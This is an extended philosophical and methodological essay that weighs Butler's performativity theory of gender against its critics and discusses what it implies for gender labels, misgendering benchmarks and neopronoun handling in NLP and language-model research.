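Martha Nussbaum made the best-known philosophical attack on Butler in *The Professor of Parody*, a 1999 essay in The New Republic. She finds much of the theory plausible but old, since John Stuart Mill had already called women's supposed nature artificial in 1869. Her main objection is to premise 5 and the kind of change that follows from it. She argues that parodying a norm does nothing for a woman who is hungry, illiterate or beaten by her husband. Laws on rape and sexual harassment improved, she says, because feminists organised to change them, and mockery by slaves was not what ended slavery.

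Nussbaum adds that Butler gives no reason to prefer one kind of subversion to another. A student who tears down the posters of a lesbian and gay law students' association also defies a norm. Explaining why this is wrong requires principles about how people ought to treat one another, which Butler refuses to supply.

The first part of the objection is somewhat unfair to the original essay. Butler wrote there that changing social relations means changing the conditions that give rise to individual acts, and warned against a politics confined to the acts themselves. In the 1999 preface, Butler also describes how several years on the board of an international gay and lesbian human rights organisation led to a higher opinion of universal principles. The second part is harder to answer. Butler declines to say which acts are subversive, arguing that this depends on the context and changes over time.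 A defender can reply that any real act of resistance takes place among people who already share some values, such as equality, but those values come from outside the theory. Neither part of the objection counts against the premises as a description of how gender works, since an accurate account of a practice need not say what should replace it.

Nussbaum also questions premise 4. Babies seem to want food, comfort and mastery of their surroundings before any culture has shaped them, and she thinks such desires help to explain why people can resist norms at all. She grants that adults treat babies according to gender from early on. In experiments, adults who believed a baby was a boy bounced it and heard its crying as anger, while adults who believed the same baby was a girl cuddled it and heard its crying as fear. These results support Butler's claim that people enforce gender norms. Because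 desires such as hunger are not a gender, they defeat only an extreme version of premise 4, in which repeated acts produce the whole of a person's inner life. Butler has since denied that version.

### Felt gender identity

Some trans writers object more directly to premise 4. Jay Prosser argued in *Second Skins* (1998) that theorists had turned trans people into symbols of how unstable gender is, while many transsexual people want simply to be women or men. In Austin's terms, they want "I am a woman" to be a constative. Julia Serano, a biologist and trans woman, describes in *Whipping Girl* (2007) a persistent sense from childhood that she should have been female. She calls this her subconscious sex and distinguishes it from feminine behaviour.

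Serano's childhood is a difficulty for Butler's argument. Her family and teachers treated her as a boy, and the norms she grew up under rewarded her for acting like one. If repeated acts under norms produce a person's gender, Serano's should have made her a boy. Agnes is a similar case, because she regarded herself as female long before she learned how other people expected women to behave.

Butler could reply that norms never guarantee compliance, and that a child hears about girls as well as boys and may identify with either. In the 1999 preface, Butler says that we take other people into ourselves and are changed by it, so a deep sense of self could still have a social history. These replies make felt identity compatible with the theory, but they don't explain why one child comes to feel this way when a sibling raised under the same rules does not. Testimony such as Serano's can't show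 where the feeling comes from either, but it is good evidence that a person's sense of their gender can persist despite years of reward and punishment. So premise 4 is much less convincing about gender identity than about gender expression. Butler said in 1999 that a rewritten *Gender Trouble* would include a discussion of transgender and intersex people.

### Gender as a social position

Sally Haslanger agrees that gender is social but bases it on how a society treats people. In a 2000 paper, she defines a woman, roughly, as someone whom others systematically subordinate, economically, legally or otherwise, because of observed or imagined bodily features that they take as signs of a female role in reproduction. Mikkola (2022), in *Notes to Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender*, records that Haslanger now calls this kind of analysis "ameliorative". The goal is to find the concept of a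 woman that would best serve a purpose, in this case fighting injustice, rather than to capture what most speakers mean by the word. Charlotte Witt, whom Mikkola also discusses, likewise holds that women share a social position connected with reproduction.

This view challenges the conclusion that gender is a pattern of gendered acts, and makes premise 1 less important. A woman who never behaves in a feminine way may still earn less than a man in the same job. Haslanger can accept premise 2, but would say that the punishments are part of what it is to be a woman, not just a way of sustaining feminine behaviour.

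A defender of Butler would reply that a social position also consists of repeated acts, such as those of the employer who sets the wages. I think the disagreement is mostly about whose acts matter, which is again the problem of the unfeminine woman. Under Haslanger's definition, a woman whom nobody subordinates would not count as a woman. Haslanger accepts this consequence because the definition has a political purpose. Critics have also objected that it leaves out trans women whom other people do not see as female.

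### Sex as a biological category

The word "woman" can be a term for a sex or for a gender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender* notes that many feminists have used it as a gender term. Alex Byrne's *Are Women Adult Human Females?* (2020) treats it as a sex term and argues that women are adult human females. On his view, a girl who grew up alone on an island, with no norms and nobody to enforce them, would still become a woman. This is an objection to Butler's conclusion, and also to premise 4 if that premise is about what makes someone a woman.

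Butler invites this dispute by extending the argument to sex. Kakoliris (2025), in *Judith Butler on Gender Performativity*, summarises the theory as the claim that performative acts construct both sex and gender. Butler's own statement is more careful than this summary, which can sound like a denial that bodies exist. Butler accepts that bodies live, die, eat and feel pain, and that language does not cause sexual difference, but argues that we never encounter the difference apart from social ways of marking it. Butler also argues that sorting everyone into two sexes is a norm with consequences for people who don't fit.

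Nussbaum agrees that people could have sorted bodies differently, but objects that culture doesn't shape everything about them. In her example, women who play basketball were right to reject myths about female weakness, and also right to ask for research on women's injuries. That seems a fair limit on the 1993 book. It barely affects the five premises, which require only the claim that people enforce different norms on those they take to be female or male. Someone can hold that sex is a biological category, as Byrne does, and still accept that claim. The remaining dispute is partly about the word "woman", and usage varies too much to settle it, since many people and some legal systems already apply the word to trans women.

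### Average psychological differences

Women and men differ on average in some psychological traits, which might suggest that something precedes the acts. Janet Hyde reviewed 46 meta-analyses in *The Gender Similarities Hypothesis* (2005) and found that 78% of the differences were small or close to zero. In *Men and Things, Women and People* (2009), Su, Rounds and Armstrong found a larger difference, 0.93 standard deviations, in whether people preferred working with things or with people. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen man would be more interested in things than a randomly chosen woman about 74% of the time.

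Averages like these do little to decide between Butler and a critic. Women and men should differ after decades of reward and punishment if the first two premises are true, but they should also differ if their dispositions were different from birth. Evidence about hormone exposure before birth is more useful. In 1992, Sheri Berenbaum and Melissa Hines reported that girls with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, which exposes a fetus to unusually high levels of male-typical hormones, spent more time with toys usually preferred by boys than their unaffected female relatives did. Social treatment could explain part of the result, but probably not all of it.

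Premise 4 is more defensible as a claim about what makes behaviour *gendered* than as a claim that biology contributes nothing to how women and men behave, which is false. Hormones may incline a child towards toy trucks, but they can't explain why a society regards trucks as boys' toys or why adults worry when a girl prefers them. Custom can also make an average difference look universal. West and Zimmerman give the example of height and strength, which overlap considerably between the sexes. Heterosexual couples tend to pair a taller, stronger man with a smaller woman, so the man in a given couple is usually better able to lift something heavy.

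## What the performativity argument asks of language research

Butler's theory is about how people come to have a gender, so it doesn't directly determine what a researcher should enter in the gender column for a drill review by "Andrea M." Larson's answer is that it depends on what the researcher wants to find out, which is more permissive than a reader of Butler might expect.

### Three views of gender and four guidelines

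Larson compares the folk view, the performative view and a view from social psychology, where researchers assume a masculine pole and a feminine pole and measure how close each person is to each pole. The Bem Sex Role Inventory, a questionnaire from 1974, counts self-reliance and athleticism as masculine and sympathy and loyalty as feminine, so a woman can get a high masculinity score.

Larson doesn't think any of these views suits every study. The folk view may suit studies of how people's language relates to their own ideas about gender, since many people hold that view. The performative view suits research on trans communities that use language to resist the folk view, or on people who borrow another gender's habits of speech. A company that sells running shoes may only want to find independent, athletic customers. A questionnaire about traits would help it more than "male" and "female"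 labels, if it could persuade customers to fill one in.

Trait questionnaires go out of date. Bem's relied on the stereotypes of the early 1970s, and Larson cites a 1997 analysis by Twenge which found that women's masculinity scores had risen steadily over 15 years. Women may have changed, or people may have stopped thinking of self-reliance as masculine. Either way, a high masculinity score no longer set a woman apart as it once had.

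Larson proposes four guidelines for anyone who uses gender as a variable:

1. State the theory of gender behind the research question.
2. Avoid the variable unless the question requires it.
3. Explain how each person or text got its label.
4. Respect the difficulty that people may have in describing their own gender.

The reasons are partly ethical. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles for American research on human subjects, tells researchers to respect participants' considered choices, avoid harming them, and distribute the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Larson also appeals to ordinary scientific practice, because readers can't check a finding about gender without knowing what the researchers counted as gender.

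A one-sentence definition from earlier research can be enough for the first guideline. The second is mostly a warning against comparing women's answers with men's just because the data make it easy, though Larson makes an exception for checking a system for bias. Many well-known studies fall short of the third. Koppel and colleagues, for example, said that their corpus came with authors' genders but didn't say how anyone had determined them. Other studies took their labels from the same kind of writing that the program later had to classify, which is circular.

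The fourth guideline has no neat solution. A form with two options leaves some people out, and adding "other" may insult them. A long list of genders may reveal to participants that the study is about gender. An empty text box avoids these problems, but then the researcher has to sort the answers.

Larson had tried the text box in a 2016 study of law students' writing, and participants described their gender in eight different ways. Larson grouped "F", "Fem", "Female" and "female" as "Gender F", and "Cis Male", "M", "Male" and "Masculine" as "Gender M", choosing the odd names to keep readers from taking the categories as natural. Larson admits that the result was still a binary that matches the folk view. None of the eight answers named a third gender, so it's hard to see how the result could have been anything else. The grouping lost some information, since "Cis Male" indicates something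 about a person's history that "Masculine" does not, but critics can see what was lost because Larson published the grouping.

Larson calls self-identification the gold standard for labels, with some reservations. A 76-year-old American woman and a 20-year-old who recently moved from Turkey to Germany may both write "female" and mean different things by it. And a researcher studying whether a teacher treats girls and boys differently needs to know which gender the teacher takes each child to be.

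### How researchers treat gender in practice

Devinney and colleagues used performativity to guide their survey of 176 papers on gender bias in NLP. They collected 126 papers in mid-2020, mostly from the bibliography of an earlier survey, and drew another 50 at random from the results of a keyword search in September 2021. Gender was treated as binary in 118 of the 126 papers from the first round (93.6%) and 41 of the 50 from the second (82%). A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, though some of it could come from the change in how they collected papers. About half the papers in each round never clearly defined gender.

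Later papers sometimes apply the first-round figure to the whole survey. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025), for instance, reports that over 93% of the 176 papers used a gender binary, but the correct total is 159, or about 90%. This small error hides the improvement between the rounds.

Pronouns were the most common proxy, used in 52 papers. Lists of gendered words came next (46), followed by matched pairs such as "king" and "queen" (35) and first names (29), and some papers used several of these. Eighteen papers relied on annotators' labels and at most seven on profile photographs. Only one of the 50 papers in the second round used authors' own statements of their gender. However, much of this research studies words such as "nurse" and "she" rather than people, so it could not meet Larson's gold standard of asking people how they identify.

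A researcher can use only "he" and "she" without believing that there are only two genders, so the binary count probably overstates how many researchers hold the folk view. Devinney and colleagues had a separate category for papers that claimed a fundamental difference between women and men, with 12 papers from the first round and one from the second.

The folk view can also enter a study less openly. Several papers reused a list of words that supposedly have a gender by definition, and the list includes "uterus" and "ovarian cancer". Other papers dismiss "he gave birth" as meaningless, although some trans men give birth. In these cases the researchers tied a pronoun to a type of body, probably without intending to say anything about trans people.

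About a fifth of the first-round papers acknowledged that gender isn't binary but still used a binary method, and the share rose to about a third in the second round. Sun and colleagues' 2019 review, for example, recommends future work on nonbinary genders but defines gender bias as a preference for one gender "over the other".

Changing the method takes more work than adding a caveat, as Devinney and colleagues found in an earlier project. They wanted to compare how news articles discussed women, men and nonbinary people. The articles hardly mentioned nonbinary people, and the category meant for them mostly contained groups of women and men together, so the researchers had to collect more text from another source.

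A later review suggests that researchers acknowledge the limits of using two genders much more often than they change their methods. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI published at four leading venues over ten years. Of the 151 that studied gender, 138 (91%) considered only two genders, and 114 of those 138 named this as a limitation. The usual excuse was that the available datasets had only two labels. The review covers some of the same years as the 2022 survey, so it can't show whether practice has changed since.

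In speech research, *Beyond the binary* (2024) similarly found that 86% of 107 papers treated gender as binary and 74% never defined it, with signs of improvement from 2023. Hobbs (2025) examined 55 articles on sexuality and bias in NLP and found that most did not clearly define sexuality either.

Work that goes beyond the binary is growing. In *Queer NLP*, Weber, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 86 papers on language technology and queer people, including 19 that they added from a single 2025 conference. They left out papers that treat gender as purely binary, so their survey doesn't give a new figure for how common that treatment is.

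Some researchers have a good reason to keep two categories. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares the genders that language models assign to workers in various jobs with official American employment figures. Those figures count only women and men, so there would have been nothing to compare a third category with. The paper acknowledges this and says that it therefore can't measure how the models represent nonbinary people. This seems to be the kind of openness that Larson wanted, even though the paper would be counted as binary in a survey.

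### From a theory of gender to a claim about labels

If gendered meanings depend on conventions, as the performativity argument holds, then anyone who guesses a writer's gender from a name or a habit of style is applying the conventions they know. The label therefore records how a person or program interpreted the evidence at a particular time and place.

This argument doesn't depend on Butler's most disputed premise, that there is no gender identity behind people's acts. Julia Serano could accept the argument, since strangers can misread a woman's gender no matter how long she has known she is a woman. Even someone who holds the folk view could agree that a list of first names records what parents in one country have tended to call their children.

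The performativity argument is weaker for labels that people give themselves, because nobody has guessed them from cues in a text. Still, Devinney and colleagues point out that telling others your name and pronouns is itself part of performing gender, and the options on a form limit what anyone can say. The argument also has little bearing on an "F" for sex on a birth record, unless one follows Butler in extending the theory to sex.

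Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, provide some evidence that perceived gender depends on the reader and the setting. They had 1,060 American adults hold three-minute chats with language models instructed to come across as anything from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6). After each chat, the participants rated the model on the same scale. They knew they were talking to an AI, so there was no person whose gender their ratings could get right or wrong.

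People's ratings of chatbots given the same instruction varied with the topic and the rater. When the models were meant to sound masculine, people rated conversations about relationships as less masculine than conversations about sport. Models meant to sound neither masculine nor feminine averaged 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. Women rated these chats as a little more masculine than men did, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). One participant rated a "very feminine" chatbot as slightly masculine because its knowledge of mixed martial arts reminded them of a husband or brother.

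But the participants must have shared many of the same conventions in their readings, because on average the ratings moved steadily from masculine to feminine as the instructions did. A label that records such a reading can be accurate in the way an old price tag is. A tag from 1990 correctly shows what the shop charged then and is useful for a history of prices, but it is a poor guide to what the item costs today.

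Performativity gives a reason to expect a classifier to work, since decades of reward and punishment should make women's and men's writing differ on average. Koppel and colleagues' 77% accuracy is therefore not evidence against the theory. The theory rules out only the further conclusion that the program has found a fixed trait that authors carry into everything they write.

The performativity argument also gives researchers a reason to recheck a gender label before using it in a new setting. Dinan and colleagues' move from Yelp reviewers to Reddit comments illustrates the risk. Wording that sounds feminine in a restaurant review may not sound feminine in an argument about football, so a classifier's confidence on reviews is weak evidence of its accuracy on Reddit comments.

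The performativity argument still leaves room for measurement. *Investigating students' gender expression and its relation to sense of belonging* (2026), a study of American physics courses, takes its framework from Butler and examines discrepancies between how students understand their own gender expression and how other people do. A follow-up, *Gender expression appraisals in introductory physics courses* (2026), compares its results with the earlier study's to see which patterns recur at other institutions. If gender expression depends on its setting, repeating the study in another setting tests both the original result and part of the theory.

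It often helps just to say whose interpretation a gender label records. For example, *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) defines gender as the category each model attributes to an imaginary writer, coded as girl, boy or non-binary, and makes no claim about anyone's sex.

Calado (2025) would probably think a clearer definition is not enough. In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado argues that NLP researchers have learned from Butler that gender is constructed but have mostly missed the claim that gender categories also regulate people. A column headed "perceived gender" may be accurately named and still have no place for a nonbinary writer. Calado reads Butler fairly, but it doesn't follow that every stored label strengthens a norm. A label that nobody uses regulates no one, so the effect must depend on what people build with the labels.

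### Labelling words instead of people

If a gender label records someone's reading of a writer's gender, researchers can study the conventions behind that reading instead of the individual writers. Large collections of text seem well suited to this. Devinney and colleagues argue that such collections, taken as a whole, show how a society produces its gender categories rather than how any one person performs or experiences gender.

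Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026) base their study of fiction, *Crossing the Gender Binary*, on Butler's claim that gendered meanings build up through repetition. If so, a language model trained on a vast amount of text should have learned which words repetition has made likely in a given sentence. They place words for people on a scale from gender-specific, such as "woman", to generic, such as "person", and write that the scale "plots words, not persons".

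They used 336 works from a series of science fiction classics and 700 randomly chosen novels from the same period, mostly the twentieth century. After removing sentences in which "man" meant humanity in general, they repeatedly sampled sentences containing "man", "woman", "person" or their plurals from each collection. They then hid the word and had RoBERTa, a language model that fills in gaps, predict the five most likely replacements. A second model, Gemini, classified each replacement as masculine, feminine, neutral or something else.

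| Hidden word | Collection | Masculine prediction | Feminine prediction | Neutral prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man/men | General fiction | 41.7% | 8.2% | 27.7% |
| man/men | Science fiction | 39.8% | 9.5% | 30.1% |
| woman/women | General fiction | 16.8% | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| woman/women | Science fiction | 17.2% | 34.4% | 26.9% |
| person/people | General fiction | 14.9% | 7.5% | 52.4% |
| person/people | Science fiction | 11.4% | 5.1% | 57.4% |

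The model replaced "woman" with a masculine word about twice as often as it replaced "man" with a feminine one. When it gave "person" a gender, it chose a masculine word about twice as often as a feminine one. In a sentence from Ursula Le Guin's *The Word for World Is Forest*, women run the cities and towns of another planet. With "women" hidden, RoBERTa's first choice was "men", with a probability of 0.747. Its prediction followed the usual arrangement of gender instead of the one Le Guin had imagined.

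Science fiction moved both gendered words towards neutral ones, but only by two or three percentage points, and it barely changed how often a masculine word replaced "woman". Liu and colleagues also noticed that "person" seemed to replace "man" more often in sentences that counted or ranked people, as in "the last person in the world", and "woman" more often in sentences that sorted people into types, as in "the sort of person who". This is only a suggestion, since it comes from six illustrative examples for each word.

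The method avoids misgendering authors because it never assigns them a gender. It still assigns genders to words, and its predictions reflect RoBERTa's training text, so they may differ from what a novel's first readers expected. The researchers also pooled the whole period because samples from single decades would have been too small. They therefore couldn't tell whether a sentence about women running a city became less surprising as more authors wrote such sentences. Butler's claim that repetition can shift a norm implies that such sentences should become less surprising. A good test of this would probably need a separate model trained on each decade's writing.

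## The case for self-declared gender and more categories

Some researchers would keep the gender column but change how it is filled in. They object that someone other than the person being labeled usually chooses the label, often from a name or a guess, and that the column allows too few answers. Under their proposal, Andrea's drill review would get whatever label Andrea picked from a form with more than two options.

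The main argument for self-declared gender is that each person is the "ultimate authority" on their own gender identity, a view Cao and Daumé describe as gender self-determination. A person's own statement therefore overrides whatever their name or photograph may suggest. This fits the view of trans writers such as Serano, who argue against Butler that a gender identity can exist before anyone else recognises it.

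### Misgendering and erasure

Labels that other people assign to someone can also do harm. Cao and Daumé studied coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. A recruiter's software may use it to gather a candidate's experience from a résumé. If the candidate has transitioned and changed his pronouns, the software may treat his earlier self as a different person and miss some of his jobs. A search engine that ranks pages by how often they mention someone may overlook pages about a person who uses a neopronoun. Some people have used neopronouns, such as xe/xem/xyr, instead of "he", "she" or "they" since at least the 1970s.

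These cases are hypothetical, but Cao and Daumé also tested five coreference systems on 95 documents, including Wikipedia articles about nonbinary people and fan fiction. The systems recognised at least 95% of the uses of "he" and "she" as referring to someone, about 90% of "they" and about 13% of neopronouns. Two of the five never recognised a neopronoun.

For *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021), Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues asked 19 nonbinary people familiar with AI to try demonstrations of three language tasks and say what could go wrong. For each task, more than 84% thought of a bad outcome for nonbinary people. One was misgendering, as when software for signing leases makes a tenant who uses "they" sign as "he" or "she". Another was erasure, the denying or obscuring of nonbinary genders. Some nonbinary people choose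 a single letter as a name, and a program that looks for names may not recognise "A Boyd" as a person. An employer who used it to scan résumés might reject that applicant.

The survey asked about what could happen rather than what had happened, and all but two respondents were white, so it is better at identifying risks than at showing how common they are. Dev and colleagues also suggest that erasure reinforces itself, because programs that learn from text that rarely mentions nonbinary people produce more such text, which authors and later programs then learn from.

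Using only two gender categories can also hide unfairness. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) measured how strongly seven language models associated personality and character traits with different genders. ALBERT showed no bias between women and men, so an audit limited to those categories would have passed it, but it showed the most bias of any model when the comparison included neopronouns. RoBERTa-large was the most biased between women and men, yet had little or no bias involving neopronouns.

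### How a pronoun test works

Researchers usually test for misgendering by telling a model someone's pronouns and checking whether it uses them. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) gives a model a person's name and pronouns, then a sentence with a gap to fill, such as "Aamari needs your history book. Could you lend it to ___?"

The model has eleven options, all in the form that the grammar requires: "him", "her", "them" and eight neopronouns, including "xem". For a model that writes from left to right, the researchers put each option p in the gap and calculate the model's loss, a number that is lower when the model finds the completed text more probable. The option with the lowest loss counts as the model's answer:

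answer = argmin_p loss(text with p in the gap)

If Aamari's pronouns are he/him, the right answer is "him", which is also a very common word after "lend it to". If the pronouns are they/them, the right answer is "them", which is harder because "them" usually refers to several people rather than one. If the pronouns are xe/xem, the right answer is "xem", which may hardly ever appear in the model's training data. If the loss is 2.9 with "her", 3.0 with "him" and 3.6 with "xem", the model's answer is "her", which has the lowest loss but is wrong. GPT-J, one of the models in the study, answered "her" to this item.

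The test is easy for a person because the declaration lists all of Aamari's pronouns, including "xem". A model that fails has given more weight to patterns learned in training than to the declaration it was just given.

### Scores in 2023 and since

Hossain and colleagues tested 19 models, all of them small by later standards. Average accuracy in using a person's stated pronouns was 75.9% for "he" and "she", 34.2% for singular "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. Picking at random from eleven options would have scored 9.1%. A person's name often affected the models' choice of pronoun more than the stated pronouns did. When the stated pronouns were he/him, the models were right 92.1% of the time if the name was typically male and 34.7% if it was typically female.

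Scores on this kind of test have since risen considerably. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran an updated version on five newer models, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | he | they | xe | he, with examples | they, with examples | xe, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 98.2% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 99.1% | 100% | 86.4% | 96.3% | 100% |
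| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 94.2% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 64.4% | 55.7% | 76.3% | 79.4% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 24.0% | 46.5% | 77.9% | 99.7% | 92.6% |

Tang and colleagues' own scores hardly support their conclusion that GPT-4o and Claude 4 still have trouble with neopronouns such as "xe". They suggest that DeepSeek-V3 did badly because it had less English training data, but more likely it misinterpreted the format until it was given examples. Less training data could explain a low score on "xe", but not a score of 21% on "he", which is common in any large collection of English.

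Models do worse when they have to write freely. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, asked 22 models to continue a text that used one set of pronouns, and checked whether the continuation used the same set. Averaged over eleven sets of pronouns, accuracy was 0.75 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for GPT-2, a model from 2019. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored low partly because almost half of its continuations contained no pronouns, which the test counts as failures even though they don't misgender anyone.

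The index averages seven measures, and two parts of its design are questionable. The score for recognising pronouns is 1/(1 + σ/μ), where μ is the mean accuracy across the sets of pronouns and σ is the standard deviation. A model that was right 20% of the time for every set would get a perfect 1, the same as a model that was always right. The index also includes prompts such as "My friend is a doctor", which don't indicate the friend's gender. No model continued these with a neopronoun. Shan and colleagues count this as a failing, because their ideal is for every set except "they" to appear equally often. But the friend has not declared any pronouns, and few people use "xe", so the principle of self-declaration gives no reason to expect it here.

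Rewriting is a more realistic test, since many people ask chatbots to edit their messages. Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026), in *ProText*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts as journalism or as comedy. When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she" in line with gender stereotypes. One message called a Mrs. Thompson "they", and GPT-4o changed this to "she" everywhere except inside a quotation. The models also sometimes read singular "they" as plural, and changed a single roofer to "these guys".

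Models also make more pronoun errors when a text mentions a second person. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) cites an English test from 2024 in which one extra sentence about somebody else cut accuracy by 34%. People make almost no mistakes on the same task. In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) ran a similar test on seven models in German, where nouns and articles also mark gender. Average accuracy was 66.5% for "er" (he), 63.2% for "sie" (she), 66.7% for the neopronoun "xier" and 23.5% for another neopronoun, "en". Most errors repeated the other person's pronoun. So once a text has introduced "xier", the models' main difficulty seems to be keeping track of who is who, a problem that affects people whatever their pronouns. Without that introduction, the models almost never used a neopronoun, even after a gender-neutral noun.

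Mewes and colleagues did not test chatbots or reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They cite a 2026 paper by Gautam in which reasoning models did barely better than chance when an English text mentioned several people. The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

### Why rare pronouns are harder

Neopronouns are scarce in the text that models learn from. Dev and colleagues counted about 15 million uses of "he" in English Wikipedia and 4,500 of "xe", most of which referred to a company called Xe. "They" was about as common as "she" but was often plural.

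A pronoun's scarcity also affects how a model processes it. Before training, most developers build a vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words such as "her" become one piece. Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) show in *Tokenization Matters* that "xem" stays split into "x" and "em". Other words share those pieces, so what the model has learned about the pieces is a poor guide to how "xem" is used.

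Ovalle and colleagues found signs that models don't treat "xe" as a pronoun. They had four small models choose between a correct sentence and versions with a word such as "the" or "those" in front of the pronoun. The models chose an ungrammatical version at least 85% of the time with "xe", compared with at most 24% of the time with "he".

The researchers then gave each neopronoun its own entry in the vocabulary and trained the models further on text that used it. Accuracy rose to as much as 58.4%, compared with 14.1% after further training with neopronouns split into fragments as usual. Splitting therefore lowers accuracy in addition to the effect of having few examples.

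### Two rules for the gender column

If Andrea enters "nonbinary" on the review site's form, then under self-determination Andrea is nonbinary, however the review sounds. On Butler's theory, the entry is one more gendered act, not a report of an inner gender. Supporters of self-declaration therefore record what a person says and let it override other evidence. Someone who follows the performativity argument would record who said or perceived what, and when, without treating any entry as the person's gender.

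Better forms do not resolve this disagreement. A database stores a self-chosen "nonbinary" as indefinitely as a guessed "female", and somebody still has to choose the categories on a list of twelve genders. Dev and colleagues want nonbinary people to have a central part in designing these systems, but they also doubt that language models should represent gender as discrete values. They argue that sorting people into fixed units would marginalize some of them however many units there were. Liu and colleagues note that research on bias has mostly treated gender categories as stable and measured the stereotypes around them. Adding categories could leave that approach unchanged.

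Austin's example of naming a ship suggests a partial compromise. The person who names a ship decides what it is called because everyone accepts their right to do so, not because they have special knowledge of its name. Andrea's authority could likewise be a right to decide rather than better knowledge of an inner fact. A follower of Butler could accept this more easily than Serano, who thinks she knew something true about herself.

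Many people who want to prevent misgendering don't rely on either theory. Mewes and colleagues start from the position that misgendering is impolite and harmful, and that models should respect people's identities. If a man named Robert asks his colleagues to call him Bob, they can agree without a theory of names. Nor does the harm depend on where gender comes from. Tang and colleagues cite research that links repeated misgendering with anxiety and depression, although such a link can't show how much of the distress misgendering causes.

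Someone who holds the folk view may object that "he" and "she" indicate a person's sex, so using the pronoun a person asks for could mean saying something false. The comparison with "Bob" doesn't account for that possibility. The objection is weaker against "they" and "xe", which don't indicate sex.

The argument that people should be called what they call themselves is convincing for a chatbot that writes about people. It applies less to data that isn't used to address or describe anyone. For example, researchers studying how shoppers respond to women's reviews still need to know which reviewers the shoppers think are women. They can record this separately from self-declared gender and label it as the shoppers' impression.

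### When a label changes

Cao and Daumé examined the assumptions about gender in about 150 natural language processing papers that mentioned the word "gender". Of the 74 papers where they could tell whether gender was treated as changeable, 94.5% treated it as fixed. Some inferred a person's gender from a list of names. Others collected years of a person's posts and assumed that the person's current gender applied to every post. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their test, which gives each person a single set of pronouns and ignores any later change of name or gender.

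Adding a date to each label would help, but a person can also use different pronouns in different places on the same day. Six of the 19 people in Dev and colleagues' survey used more than one set of pronouns. Some nonbinary people accept "she" at work, where they are not out, and use "they" elsewhere. A program that copied "they" into a work setting could out the person to their employer.

The candidate whose résumé spans a transition faces the same danger. If software can't connect his old name and pronouns with his new ones, it may miss part of his work history, but connecting them may out him. It is probably best to let him decide which records to link. Replacing the old label wouldn't always work, since survey respondents pointed out that healthcare requires a patient's gender history as well as their identity.

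### The "other" box

Dev and colleagues warn that treating all nonbinary genders as one third category is counterproductive, and that nonbinary people experience it as harmful. Adding "other" below "male" and "female", the simplest way to extend a form, would combine agender people, who have no gender, with genderfluid people, whose gender changes, and with members of groups such as the *hijra* of South Asia and the *muxe* of Oaxaca in Mexico. An average computed for "other" might not describe any of these groups.

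Some researchers infer the category from pronouns. In one task in Tang and colleagues' updated test, a model reads "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and must choose "male", "female" or "non-binary", with only "non-binary" counted as correct. But Hossain and colleagues had warned that using "xe" does not mean that someone is neither a man nor a woman, just as using "she" does not mean that someone is a woman. GPT-4o's score of 99.9% on the items with neopronouns therefore measures how often it matches the researchers' guesses about gender, and self-declaration was meant to replace such guesses.

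A text box like Larson's avoids a single "other" category, but it doesn't guarantee that nonbinary people will take part. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) found that even diverse speech datasets lacked queer speakers, although many were in theory open to everyone.

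## The case for not assigning gender at all

Other researchers would leave the gender column of Andrea's review empty. They object to inferring gender from a face, a voice, a name or a piece of writing without asking the person. Most accept gender that people volunteer, so they agree with supporters of self-declaration that a chatbot should use someone's stated pronouns. Their proposal matters most for people who haven't declared a gender, probably including most of the people whose reviews and posts researchers collect.

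### Reading gender from the outside

Much of the argument against assigning gender started with camera systems that guess it. *Gender is personal* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018) describes an advertising screen in a Norwegian pizzeria that guessed each customer's gender and showed salad to women and meat to men. Customers learned of this only when the screen crashed and displayed its code.

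For a longer study, *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), the same researchers interviewed 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in technology, about software that guesses gender from faces, bodies or voices. All 13 had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit for the people the software classified. Several thought gender is an inner identity that outward features may not match. One of the technologists said adding more categories wouldn't help, because no mapping from appearance to gender would be close to accurate.

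The interviewees disagreed about how much a machine's mistake would hurt. Seven thought it would hurt more than a person's, for example because they could correct a person or because a computer's output would seem objective. Three thought it would hurt about as much. The other three thought it would hurt less, and two of them said they would blame the machine's design.

The participants were responding to imagined situations, so the study can't show how often such software does harm. But accuracy wasn't their only worry. Several objected to a machine gendering people on sight or without their consent, and a more accurate machine would still do that.

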